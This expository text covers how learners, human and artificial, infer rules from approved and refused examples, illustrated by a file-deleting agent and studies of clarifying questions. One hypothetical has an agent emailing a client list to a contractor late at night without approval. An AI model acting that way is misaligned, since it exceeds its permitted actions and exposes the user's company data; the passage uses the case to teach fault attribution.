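Suppose a folder contains files A, B and C, and the agent may delete at most one. The four possible rules are to delete nothing, A, B or C, and all are equally likely at the start. The user gives one example, refusing the deletion of A. An agent that considers only this label gives "nothing" a probability of one third. If it also considers that a user who wanted B or C deleted would probably have approved that file, the probability rises to 45 percent. Further rounds of this reasoning raise it to 49 percent and eventually to 50. Under subset teaching, the same refusal would have made the agent certain that it should delete nothing.

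With more files, the agent becomes even more cautious. For n files, the final probability of "nothing" is 2/(n + 1), so after a single refusal in a folder of 1,000, it is about 0.2 percent. That is twice what the label alone would justify, but still far too low to conclude that "nothing" is correct.

Shafto and his co-authors tested their model in three experiments, with concepts based on rules, on typical examples and on cause and effect. The rule-based concepts were rectangles on a screen. Teachers tended to place positive examples at opposite corners, much as Goldman and Kearns recommend for boxes. Learners who knew that a teacher had chosen the points drew tighter rectangles around them than learners who did not know this.

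## How a learner finds the boundary by asking about borderline cases

A user who picks examples knows the rule but has to guess what the agent is unsure about. The agent knows where it is unsure, so it can pick the files itself and ask the user only for the labels. Computer scientists call this *active learning*. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compared six kinds of question a learner could ask. The simplest is the membership query, which gets only a yes or no, unlike the version discussed earlier, where each reply also included a closest contrast.

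### Four questions about the folder

Suppose the user has approved deleting `cache.tmp`, which leaves 16 of the 81 rules. The agent then asks about files that differ from `cache.tmp` in only one feature.

| The file is like `cache.tmp`, except that | May the agent delete it? | Rules left of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| it is recent | yes | 8 |
| it has no backup | yes | 4 |
| a colleague owns it | no | 2 |
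| it is not temporary | no | 1 |

Each answer, yes or no, halves the number of remaining rules. Four questions is also the minimum, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 16 possibilities. The agent has found two near misses and two near hits without knowing in advance which files would be which.

When there are many features, the agent needs more questions than a teacher needs examples, because the agent doesn't know the rule. If only two of 40 features matter, a teacher needs four examples, while an agent that changes one feature at a time needs 40 questions after the first approval. If the agent suspects that few features matter, it can change many at once, and a single approval then shows that none of the changed features matters. Searching this way, it can find the two relevant features in at most 13 questions.

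Angluin combines the one-feature-at-a-time method with *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a whole rule and the teacher either confirms it or gives a case that it gets wrong. This lets the agent learn some rules with "or". Suppose the user means "temporary files, or anything with a backup", and the agent knows that the rule never requires a feature to be absent. The agent first proposes deleting nothing, and the user replies that `cache.tmp` can be deleted. The agent then asks whether the file could still be deleted if it weren't temporary, if it weren't old, and so on. It drops each unnecessary feature until only the backup is left. It then proposes "anything with a backup", and the user replies that `export.tmp` can be deleted too. The same procedure gives "temporary", so the agent proposes the combined rule and the user confirms it. The agent has made three proposals and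 asked six yes-or-no questions.

Few people can reliably check a whole rule in their heads. Angluin replaces this check by testing each proposed rule on random labelled cases, which gives a rule that is probably approximately correct instead of exactly right.

### How far halving can go

Halving saves the most labels when the concept is a cutoff. Suppose the agent may delete files above a certain age, and the user will accept a rule that is wrong about one file in a hundred, so ε = 0.01. Dasgupta explains in *Two faces of active learning* that a learner needs about 1/ε labelled examples if it draws them at random, or 100 here. If the agent instead sorts 100 unlabelled files by age and halves the list with each question, as it did earlier with file sizes, it needs about log₂(1/ε) ≈ 6.6 answers, so seven questions are enough. If the user accepted only one error in a million, random examples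 would take about a million labels and halving would take about 20.

The agent still needs the 100 files to learn which ages are common. If nearly all the files date from the same week, an agent that halves a ten-year range will waste its early questions on ages that hardly any file has. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that questions a learner makes up can't reduce the number of examples it needs to learn a probably approximately correct rule.

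Angluin describes a way to halve any finite list of hypotheses, provided the learner can propose rules that aren't on the list. The agent proposes to delete exactly the files that a majority of the surviving rules would permit it to delete. Each correction to this proposal eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the agent needs at most six corrections for the folder's 81 rules.

A membership query can halve the list of candidate concepts only if it asks about an instance that half of them include, and there may be no such instance. Suppose an agent has to delete exactly one of 1,000 files but doesn't know which. If it asks about one file at a time, each "no" eliminates only one candidate, so it may need 999 questions. Asking the user to name the file would take one.

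*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) studies this remedy with a learner that can ask for labels and can also ask a person to search a database for a case that its current rule gets wrong. For some problems, adding search reduces the number of requests exponentially. Similarly, if one file in the folder is off limits for a reason that none of its features reveals, the agent is unlikely to find it by asking about files one at a time, so the user will have to mention it without being asked.

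### When there are too many rules to list

Most practical learners can't count the surviving hypotheses, so they estimate where the hypotheses would disagree. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes the two best-known methods. In *uncertainty sampling*, the learner uses a model to estimate each case's probability of being positive, then asks about the case whose probability is closest to one half. In *query by committee*, the learner trains several models on the labels so far and asks about the case on which they disagree most. Committees of two or three models have worked well.

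In one of Settles's examples, a program learns to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After training on 30 labeled posts, it classifies about 81 percent of posts correctly if it chose the 30 by uncertainty sampling, and 73 percent if it chose them at random.

A learner that asks only about cases near its current boundary can miss a mistake somewhere else. Dasgupta illustrates this with cases in four groups along a line, where the outer two groups contain 90 percent of the cases. A small random sample is likely to come entirely from those two groups. The learner then places its boundary near the middle and keeps asking about cases there. It never asks about a group with 5 percent of the cases that it has wrongly labelled negative. Its error stays at 5 percent however many questions it asks, although a different boundary would have an error of 2.5 percent.

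The learner can avoid this by keeping track of all the hypotheses that still fit, even if only implicitly, and asking about any case on which they disagree. It would then ask about the neglected group, because some of the cutoffs that still fit would label it differently. An agent that relied only on its best guess might never ask about a small set of protected files, because it would be confident that it was allowed to delete them.

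### Questions that people can't answer

The theory assumes that the person knows the answer. In 1992 Lang and Baum tried to train a neural network to recognize handwritten digits by having people label images that the network created. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical image was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

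These images were excellent questions for training the network, since each one lay where a 5 might turn into a 7. But nobody had written them, so people had no intended digit to recognize. Angluin and colleagues add that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends, so better images would not have entirely removed the problem.

A learner that makes up its own questions can produce cases with no right answer, so the usual remedy is to choose questions from real cases. A blurred digit that somebody wrote may be hard to read, but the writer meant a particular digit. Made-up questions don't cause this problem when an experiment supplies the answer. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast, spending a hundredth as much on materials as choosing experiments at random would have required.

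People can also be allowed to answer "I don't know". Angluin and colleagues prove that a learner can still learn several kinds of rule efficiently if the number of such answers is limited. In one version of their model, the final rule may classify the unanswered cases either way, because a case that a person can't classify is assumed not to matter. That assumption is reasonable for a blurred image, but an agent should not delete a file because its owner couldn't decide whether to keep it.

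Wrong answers are harder to handle than missing ones. Asking again helps if the errors are random slips, but not if the person makes the same mistake every time. Wrong labels also reduce the benefit of choosing questions well. According to Dasgupta's bounds, if even the best available rule disagrees with 10 percent of the labels, and the learner wants to get very close to that rule, the exponential saving in labels shrinks to roughly a factor of ten.

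### When the person hasn't decided

A case can be borderline because the learner doesn't know the answer, or because the person hasn't decided on one. After the user refused `team.tmp`, the remaining rules were evenly split on the thesis, but the user could have answered immediately. Suppose a colleague then leaves the company and transfers a hundred temporary files to the user. The user owns them, but has never considered whether the agent may delete inherited files. If the agent asks about one of them, the user has to make a decision, and may decide differently tomorrow.

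Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, use the term *concept evolution* for this shift in a person's own concept. They designed labelling tools that let people sort cases into groups while they work out what they mean by the concept, and people who used them labelled more consistently.

*Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, gives a mathematical model of how a person settles borderline cases. In their example, a person labelling web pages as about basketball or not comes to a page that sells basketball jerseys. The person skips it and others like it, then at some point decides how to label all pages about basketball clothing. In the model, each question about an undecided group has a probability β of prompting a decision, which settles the whole group for good. In the worst case,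 the learner therefore needs on the order of 1/β extra questions for each undecided group. If β is one in ten, the person will skip about nine jersey pages on average before deciding.

The extra questions help the person decide, though they look wasteful if one counts only labels. Real people may also change their minds later, which the model doesn't account for.

An agent's hypotheses may be evenly split both when the user knows the answer and when the user hasn't decided, so the agent has to use the user's answers to tell these cases apart. A user who knows the answer will usually give it quickly and treat similar cases alike, while one who hasn't decided may hesitate, skip the question or contradict an earlier answer. If the user seems undecided, the agent could show them several inherited files together, ask for a general decision, and leave all the files alone until it gets one.

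People may also need help finding borderline cases they haven't thought about. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) describes a system that shows people borderline images while they refine a vague visual concept. People who had to find such images themselves ran 7.3 searches on average and often stuck to one kind of ambiguity. One person, for example, kept searching for healthy food next to fried food. All participants preferred the system to searching by hand.

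### What people find easy to answer

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, studied questions asked by a robot called Simon. Eighteen people guided its arm to teach it to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Simon then asked three kinds of scripted questions. It performed a movement and asked whether it was right, asked for another demonstration from a new starting position, or asked about a feature of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

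| Question | Average time to answer | Ranked easiest | Ranked smartest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this movement right? | 3.3 seconds | 10 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Can you show me from here? | 24.1 seconds | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Does this feature matter? | 7.2 seconds | 5 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The differences in ease could be due to chance, but those in smartness were statistically significant. Each kind of question always went with the same task, so some of the differences may come from the tasks. The average time for feature questions falls to 4.1 seconds without the few people who didn't understand the question at first.

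The first kind of question, a membership query, asks whether a particular example belongs to the concept. It is quick to answer, but a yes can leave out a condition. One participant said yes to the robot Simon, then wrote in the survey that the answer held only for a full box of cereal. A robot that asks by performing the action can also spill the cereal, and an agent should not delete a file to find out whether deleting it was right.

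### How language-model agents ask

Language models often guess when they should ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) credits Tamkin and colleagues with showing that ambiguous tasks systematically make models perform worse. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that telling models to ask questions wasn't enough, because the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer.

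In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from each question. They removed important details from tasks that agents could otherwise complete, and gave the agents a simulated user who knew those details. The results below are for 100 tasks that require various software tools. Each agent had three attempts at each task, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeded.

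| Model | Solved without asking | Solved with asking | Extra tasks solved per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 71 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 72 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 78 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 65 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 74 | 0.07 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over its 300 attempts and solved 32 more tasks, about one for every six questions. GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions for each extra task it solved. But asking less isn't always better. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of attempts and went from solving 69 tasks to 91, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent and gained nothing.

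Agents also ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions when Pu and colleagues told it the user was a busy executive, and 266 when they told it the user was sitting beside it. With the busy executive, it still kept about two-thirds of the improvement in partial progress.

What a learner asks matters as well as how many questions it asks. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask about incomplete bug reports before a separate agent tried to fix the bugs. They rewarded the model for asking about information that tends to affect success and that a typical user could supply. For instance, a user can share an error message but probably doesn't know what order the program's internal components run in.

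| Who asks | Questions per task | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model gained 4.8 percentage points for each question it asked per task, and GPT-5 gained 2.6. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4 percent, barely above the rate without questions. Lang and Baum's network had the same weakness, since it chose questions without regard to whether anyone could answer them.

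The simulated users in both studies had the missing details, so the experiments measure how well agents recover decisions someone has already made. They don't test how well agents help a person who is still undecided.

An agent also has to realize that there is something to ask about. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that receiving the information they request would raise agents' success by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by 8.1 points when the context is unclear. Agents do far worse when a request omits a constraint than when it words one ambiguously, and answering their questions narrows that gap by only 0.1 points, to 33.6. A likely reason is that an ambiguous constraint at least alerts the agent to a boundary. If the user never mentions that colleagues' files are off limits, the agent may not recognize a colleague's temporary file as a borderline case.

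## How people generalise from examples of what is wrong

The candidate elimination algorithm can use negative examples as easily as positive ones. People find negative examples harder to learn from, but they also infer more from them than the algorithm does, because they ask why someone mentioned that particular case.

Hovland wanted to know whether people are bad at using negative examples or whether negative examples contain less information. The folder shows why these two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose a learner knows that the user's rule has exactly two requirements, which leaves 24 possible rules. Approving `cache.tmp` and `export.tmp` identifies the rule as "temporary and owned by the user", because those two files have only these two features in common. With refusals alone, the user must refuse at least five files. Two must be colleagues' temporary files, one old and one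 recent, since otherwise "temporary and old" or "temporary and recent" would still fit. Two must be the user's own files that aren't temporary, again one old and one recent for the same reason, and the fifth must be neither temporary nor the user's.

A fair test therefore has to compare two approvals with five refusals. In 1953 Hovland and Walter Weiss ran experiments of this kind, in which either the positive examples or the negative examples alone were enough to determine the concept. People still learned better from the positive ones, probably because a positive example displays every required feature, while a negative one only shows that something is missing.

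### Choosing cards

Bruner, Goodnow and Austin studied how people look for information when they can choose their own examples. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, describes one of their experiments. Participants saw 81 cards, which varied in the shape, colour and number of the figures and in the number of borders. They picked cards one at a time and learned whether each fitted a hidden rule.

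Some strategies depend on a single guess. In *successive scanning*, for example, a person who guesses "red circles" picks cards with red circles until one doesn't fit the rule. If the rule is really "red figures", all nine of those cards confirm the guess, and the person never tests the other 18 red cards.

In *conservative focusing*, a person starts from a card that fits and changes one feature at a time, as the agent did with its four questions about the folder. This finds the rule without any guessing. But Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, note that strategies that eliminate many hypotheses at once require a lot of planning and memory. People sometimes use such strategies, but mostly they keep one guess until it fails and then try another.

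### The 2-4-6 task

Wason designed a task in which that habit would almost certainly mislead people. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

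Six students announced the correct rule on their first try. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule first, most often "numbers that go up in twos", and one never announced a rule.

| | Right at first announcement | Wrong at first announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 6 | 22 |
| Sets tried beforehand, on average | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Average share of those sets that broke the real rule | 21% | 4% |

The unsuccessful students needed positive examples that their guesses ruled out, rather than more negative examples. A negative example such as 6, 4, 2 does not help against "numbers that go up in twos", because that guess excludes it too. The guess was too narrow, and only a positive example outside it, such as 1, 2, 3, can reveal that. To find one, a student had to try a set that they expected to fail.

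Some students found it hard to give up a guess even after Wason told them it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set they tried still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them, who gave up after 45 minutes, said that the middle number was the average of the other two, and later that adding the difference between the first two to the second gave the third.

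### When it makes sense to test what you expect

Psychologists often cite the 2-4-6 task as evidence of a "confirmation bias". Klayman and Ha argue that this label confuses avoiding evidence against a guess with what the students did, which was to test cases they expected to fit their guess. Klayman and Ha call this a *positive test strategy*. If a guess is too broad, testing cases that should fit it is the only way to find the error.

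Whether positive tests are a good idea depends on how common the concept is. Let p be the share of all cases that belong to the concept, and suppose that the guess covers about the same share. A positive test is then

(1 − p)/p

times as likely to expose an error as a test of a case that the guess excludes. Positive tests are better whenever the concept covers less than half of all cases, which is usual for things people want to identify, such as a disease. The 2-4-6 task breaks the other assumption, because the students' guesses covered far fewer sets than the rule did.

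For example, a user has a folder of 1,000 files and wants ten of them protected. The agent also believes that ten are protected, but it is right about only six.

| What the agent checks | Error it could find | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| A file it believes is protected | Needless protection | 4 in 10 |
| A file it believes it may delete | Overlooked protection | 4 in 990 |
| A file the user names as protected | Overlooked protection | 4 in 10 |
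| A file the user names as deletable | Needless protection | 4 in 990 |

The first check is 99 times as likely to find an error as the second, but the error it finds is less serious. Klayman and Ha make the same point about people. An employer who worries most about hiring somebody incompetent should check the applicants who look good, while a doctor dealing with a dangerous infectious disease should worry more about missed cases. Like the doctor, the agent should worry more about what its rule misses, and the third row shows a way to check for this. If the user names some protected files, the agent can check whether its rule covers them. This is still a positive test, because it starts from known members of the concept.

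A change of wording can also make positive tests more useful. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 version of Wason's task by Tweney and colleagues, in which the experimenter called increasing sets "DAX" and all others "MED" instead of answering yes or no. People tried even fewer cases they expected to fall outside their current guess, but they did much better, because they treated DAX and MED as two concepts and tested a guess about each. This suggests that naming the forbidden cases may help a learner more than describing them as whatever is not allowed.

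People also search better when they know what a violation would look like. In another of Wason's tasks, they test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They see one side of each of four cards, showing a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and choose which cards to turn over. Only the vowel and the odd number can expose a violation, but people commonly choose the vowel and the even number, or the vowel alone. In 1982 Griggs and Cox changed the rule to "if a person is drinking beer, the person must be over 19". People were then much more likely to check the right cases, the beer drinkers and the people under 19.

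### How a "no" can widen a guess

In all the models that use only the labels, refusing one file is a reason to delete more of the others only if it eliminates a rule that would have protected them. But people sometimes generalise more widely after seeing a negative example. In *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015) gave 175 students made-up discoveries, such as that Mozart's music produces alpha waves in the brain, and asked how likely it was that Nirvana's music does too. The students' average estimate across this and similar questions was 35 percent. It rose to 54 percent when they also read that a distant case, such as the sound of a falling rock, lacked the property.

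The students also wrote down a rule to explain what they had read. With the distant negative example, those who wrote a rule about the whole category, such as "music", gave Nirvana-type cases 73 percent on average, while those who wrote a rule about a subcategory, such as "classical music", gave them 24 percent. The negative example had led people towards the broadest rule that still excluded it.

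A second experiment, which asked 79 students about animals, found a somewhat smaller effect. Learning that magpies lack a property made students more willing to extend it from dogs to donkeys. *Negative evidence and inductive generalisation* (Kalish and Lawson, 2007) reports that adding a negative example to a positive one also supported generalisation in preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults.

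The explanation is what people assume about why they are hearing the example. Suppose there are 100 sounds, of which 20 are classical music, 20 are other music and 60 are noises. After hearing that Mozart produces alpha waves, a listener thinks it equally likely that only classical music does and that all music does. Then somebody mentions that a falling rock doesn't produce alpha waves.

| How the listener thinks the speaker chose the falling rock | Probability of "all music" afterwards |
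|---|---|
| At random from all sounds | 50% |
| At random from the sounds that lack the property | 57% |
| To help the listener find the rule | 64% |

In the first row, the example fits both rules equally well, so it favours neither. In the second, the falling rock was one of 60 possible choices if all music has the property and one of 80 if only classical music does, so it favours "all music" by 4 to 3. The third row uses the model that Voorspoels and colleagues propose, in which the speaker tends to pick examples that lead the listener to the right rule. A speaker who meant "classical music" would often have mentioned Metallica, because that would have ruled out "all music". Choosing something as unlike music as a falling rock suggests that the speaker had no closer negative example available.

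Voorspoels and colleagues tested this explanation on 200 people recruited online. Some learned that people in an earlier experiment had picked the negative example because it was helpful. The others chose one of 49 face-down cards, each supposedly bearing a random fact, and received the same negative example whichever card they chose. The example again made the first group generalize more widely, by 0.41 standard deviations. In the second group the effect was 0.07, and the data favoured no effect by 7 to 1. The two groups also answered different practice and filler questions, which the experimenters had chosen to make each story believable, so the cards may not account for the whole difference.

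This changes what people can infer from a far miss. When the user had approved only `cache.tmp`, the user's refusal to delete `budget.xls` eliminated "delete everything" and left the other 15 rules equally likely. A person who thought the user had chosen the budget as a helpful example would also become more confident in the broadest remaining rules, including "delete anything temporary". If the user had mentioned the budget only because it was on their mind, trying to protect it would have put a colleague's files at greater risk.

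### Rules about acts and rules about outcomes

Even when people agree on which examples broke a rule, they can disagree about what the rule is. Someone who sees a child scolded for dropping litter might infer that people mustn't drop litter, or that they mustn't leave litter on the ground, whoever dropped it. The first rule is *act-based* and prohibits causing an outcome, while the second is *consequence-based* and also prohibits allowing the outcome to happen or continue.

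In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues studied which rules people infer from examples of violations. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw violations in which someone's action caused a bad outcome, then judged new cases. They counted other harmful actions as violations, but not failures to prevent the outcome.

Nichols and colleagues explain this by the size principle. The act-based rule is narrower, because everything that violates it also violates the consequence-based rule. If there are as many ways to allow an outcome as to cause it, about half of all randomly chosen violations of the broader rule would be cases of allowing. Each example of causing therefore favours the narrower rule by 2 to 1. The size principle can explain the preference without an innate moral grammar or an emotional reaction to harmful acts.

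*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 study inferred an act-based rule from a single sample violation. Odds of 2 to 1 are weak support for that inference, so the participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw any examples.

Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation too. Most of the rules they meet are act-based, so they form an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what rules are usually like. Three studies tested whether new experience could change it:

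- Participants learned either three act-based or three consequence-based rules, and then saw examples of a new one. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome.
- Learning three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than learning one.
- Participants who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely than those who had read about act-based laws to think that a new rule covered accidents.

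These results show that people can learn such an expectation within an experiment. They reduce the need to explain the original preference for act-based rules by an innate bias, but they don't prove that the preference arose in the same way.

The rule people infer depends on who did wrong in the examples as well as on what they did. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir argue that statistical learning can explain why people acquire rules that apply only to their own group. If every known offender belongs to one group, a rule for that group fits the examples more closely than a rule for everybody. An agent whose examples of forbidden deletions all came from interns' accounts could conclude that the rule applies only to interns.

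### What people assume about cases nobody mentioned

No list of examples covers everything, so a learner also needs a default. Under what philosophers call *natural liberty*, anything that no rule forbids is allowed. Under *residual prohibition*, anything that no rule allows is forbidden.

Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, taught people a few rules and asked about a case that none of the rules mentioned. In one version, the rules determined which barns mice could enter. People who had learned that the red and yellow barns were off limits tended to infer that a mouse could enter the green one, while people who had learned that mice were allowed in those barns tended to infer that the green one was forbidden.

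Here too, people probably assume that the teacher chose the quicker way to explain the rule. Listing the exceptions is quicker when nearly everything is allowed, so a list of prohibitions suggests that the rest is fine. One participant explained that the rules had never prohibited the green barn, "so until expressed it is allowed".

The evidence for this pattern is stronger for people who learned prohibitions than for people who learned permissions. In the first two studies, with 114 and 49 participants, those who had learned prohibitions favoured natural liberty more often than chance would explain, while the answers of those who had learned permissions didn't differ significantly from chance. In a later study with 93 participants, the two groups differed very clearly. A third group, which learned one rule of each type, answered more like the prohibition group. So natural liberty seems to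 be the more common default, although people are less ready to assume it when the action might do harm.

Gaus and Nichols also argue that natural liberty is the better default for a society because it lets people explore new situations without waiting for permission. *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* disputes the philosophical case for this default, objecting that a thought experiment Gaus relies on shows only that any moral concern wins by default when nothing else is at stake. The experiments can't settle this dispute because they show what people infer, not what they should infer. Regardless, for an agent with permission to delete files, the benefits of exploration are small compared with the harm a mistake could do.

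The user may not realize that any of this is left open. Suppose they show an agent two past mistakes, deleting `team.tmp` and deleting `thesis.doc`, and say nothing else. Later the agent finds `budget.xls` and notices that an automatic clean-up is about to delete the thesis.

| Default for unmentioned cases | The prohibition covers | May the agent delete the budget? | What does it do about the clean-up? |
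|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Acts | Yes | It may ignore it |
| Allowed | Outcomes | Yes | It must stop it |
| Forbidden | Acts | No | It must leave it alone |
| Forbidden | Outcomes | No | It has no permitted option |

All four agents agree with the user about both examples. The last one can't comply, because it has to prevent the loss of the thesis but has no permission to interfere with the clean-up. More examples of forbidden deletions wouldn't help it. The user would have to approve an action or tell the agent what to do when no rule applies.

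## Working out which feature made an example forbidden

*Attribution ambiguity* is uncertainty about which feature of a negative example made it negative. Near misses avoid it, but people mostly refuse things as they come up, and those things usually differ from the permitted cases in several ways.

### Two refusals that share a feature

This example returns to the point where the user has approved only `cache.tmp` and 16 rules remain. The user now refuses two files that belong to a colleague.

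| File | Temporary | Older than 30 days | Owned by the user | Backed up | May the agent delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cache.tmp` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `minutes.tmp` | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| `slides.tmp` | yes | yes | no | no | no |

`minutes.tmp` differs from `cache.tmp` in ownership and age, so refusing it leaves the 12 rules that require at least one of those two features. `slides.tmp` differs from `cache.tmp` in ownership and backup, and refusing it as well leaves ten rules.

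Eight of the ten rules require the user to own the file. The other two require it to be old and backed up, and one of those also requires it to be temporary. If either of these two is right, the user protected the first file because it was recent and the second because it had no backup, and a colleague owned both by coincidence. If every rule is weighted equally, the probability that ownership matters has risen from 50 to 80 percent. This is not proof, and both of the rules that ignore ownership would let the agent delete `team.tmp`.

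Further refusals may not show whether a file was forbidden because of its owner or its age. If the colleague joined last week, all of their files are recent, so each one refused would have both features.

A near hit works better. Suppose the user refuses `minutes.tmp`, then approves a file that is just like `cache.tmp` except that it is recent. The approval eliminates every rule that requires old files, so age can't explain the refusal. The four remaining rules all require ownership. In effect, the approval retroactively makes `minutes.tmp` a near miss. The agent could have asked the user about the recent file.

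### One label on a whole run

Suppose a user asks an agent to brief a contractor on a project. At eleven at night, the agent emails the contractor a list of the company's clients without anyone's approval, and the user marks the run as forbidden. Any of several features of the run could be the reason.

| Where the fault lies | What was wrong | What the agent should do next time |
|---|---|---|
| One step | It attached the client list | Never email the list to anyone |
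| A combination | Staff may have the list and contractors may have other files | Keep the list from contractors |
| The outcome | Client details left the company | Prevent that, whoever is sending them |
| A missing step | Nobody approved the email | Ask, then send it |
| A fact outside the record | One client had asked for confidentiality | Remove that client and send the rest |

An agent could also conclude that it should have waited until morning.

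All of these explanations predict the same "no", so the label isn't evidence for one over another. Even if the user forbids some combination of only four features (the list, the contractor, the late hour and the lack of approval), there are 15 possible combinations, and the bad run contains every one.

Comparisons narrow this down quickly. If the user says the same email would have been fine with approval, the combination must include the lack of approval, which leaves eight combinations. If the user adds that the email would have been just as bad at noon, four are left.

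The missing step is harder to find than this suggests, because a log lists only what the agent did, and there are countless things it didn't do. A reader can tell that the agent acted without approval only if somebody thought to record approvals. The label also doesn't specify whether the rule covers acts or outcomes, and people bring their own assumptions to that question, as the experiments on moral rules showed.

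### Changing one thing at a time

Language researchers found the same problem in much simpler programs. If horror films tend to get bad reviews, a program that learns to label reviews as positive or negative may treat the word "horror" as a criticism. Ordinary test reviews won't expose the mistake, because horror films tend to get bad reviews in the test set too.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and the reverse, changing only what was necessary. Each film then appears once with each label, so its genre no longer predicts the label. They trained a small neural network on the original reviews, the rewritten ones or both, and measured its accuracy on a task where guessing would score 50 percent.

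| Trained on | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A rewrite took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. Two people rewrote each review, and on average their changes overlapped by only 25.5 percent. So people who agree that a review is negative and try to change as little as possible still change different words.

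*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) used such edits to test language models. A *contrast set* is a group of small variations on one test case, most of which change the correct answer. For example, a caption about two dogs in a photograph becomes a caption about three. Researchers who knew the material well wrote contrast sets for ten language tasks. On questions that require arithmetic about a passage, a leading model of the time scored 79.9 on the original test and 54.2 on the contrast sets. On film reviews, model accuracy fell from 93.8 percent to 84.2 percent, while people scored about 94 percent on both versions.

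Most of these edits took one to three minutes each, though those for grammatical analysis took 15 minutes. Gardner and colleagues note that a contrast set can reveal errors in a model's boundary but can't show that the boundary is correct, because nobody can write every variation.

Training on the edited examples worked less well than the results on film reviews suggested. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) studies a task in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another. Edited pairs helped the program handle new kinds of text, but no more than the same number of ordinary examples did.

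Joshi and He (2021) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the first sentence is about two children eating pizza, and the second, "the two children are eating something", follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence makes it false. A model trained only on edits of this kind learns to check the verb. The word "two" stays the same whether the second sentence is true or false, so it looks irrelevant, and the model may accept "the three children are eating something".

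The same thing could happen in the folder. If the user's only contrasts are pairs like `cache.tmp` and `team.tmp`, which are both temporary, a learner that weighs features by how well they predict the label will give "temporary" no weight, so it will delete the thesis. Candidate elimination avoids this error only because it keeps "temporary and owned by the user" on its list.

Joshi and He measured the effect by training models on 1,400 examples, either ordinary ones or pairs in which the edit only inserted words.

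| Trained on | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced words | Tested on added or removed "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |

The model learned one difference well from the edits but got worse at others. Edits can also strengthen a false cue. Contradictions were already common among sentences containing words such as "not", and the edits made them even more common. Models trained on the edited data then did worse on sentences that contained such a word but were not contradictions.

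In a simplified mathematical model, Joshi and He prove that a learner can do worse with edits to only some of the genuine features than with no edits. If the misleading features are as strong as the genuine ones, this happens whenever the edited features carry less than about 77 percent of the genuine signal. They also found that accuracy on new text rose when they added more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed. This fits the result for teaching sets, where every requirement needs its own near miss.

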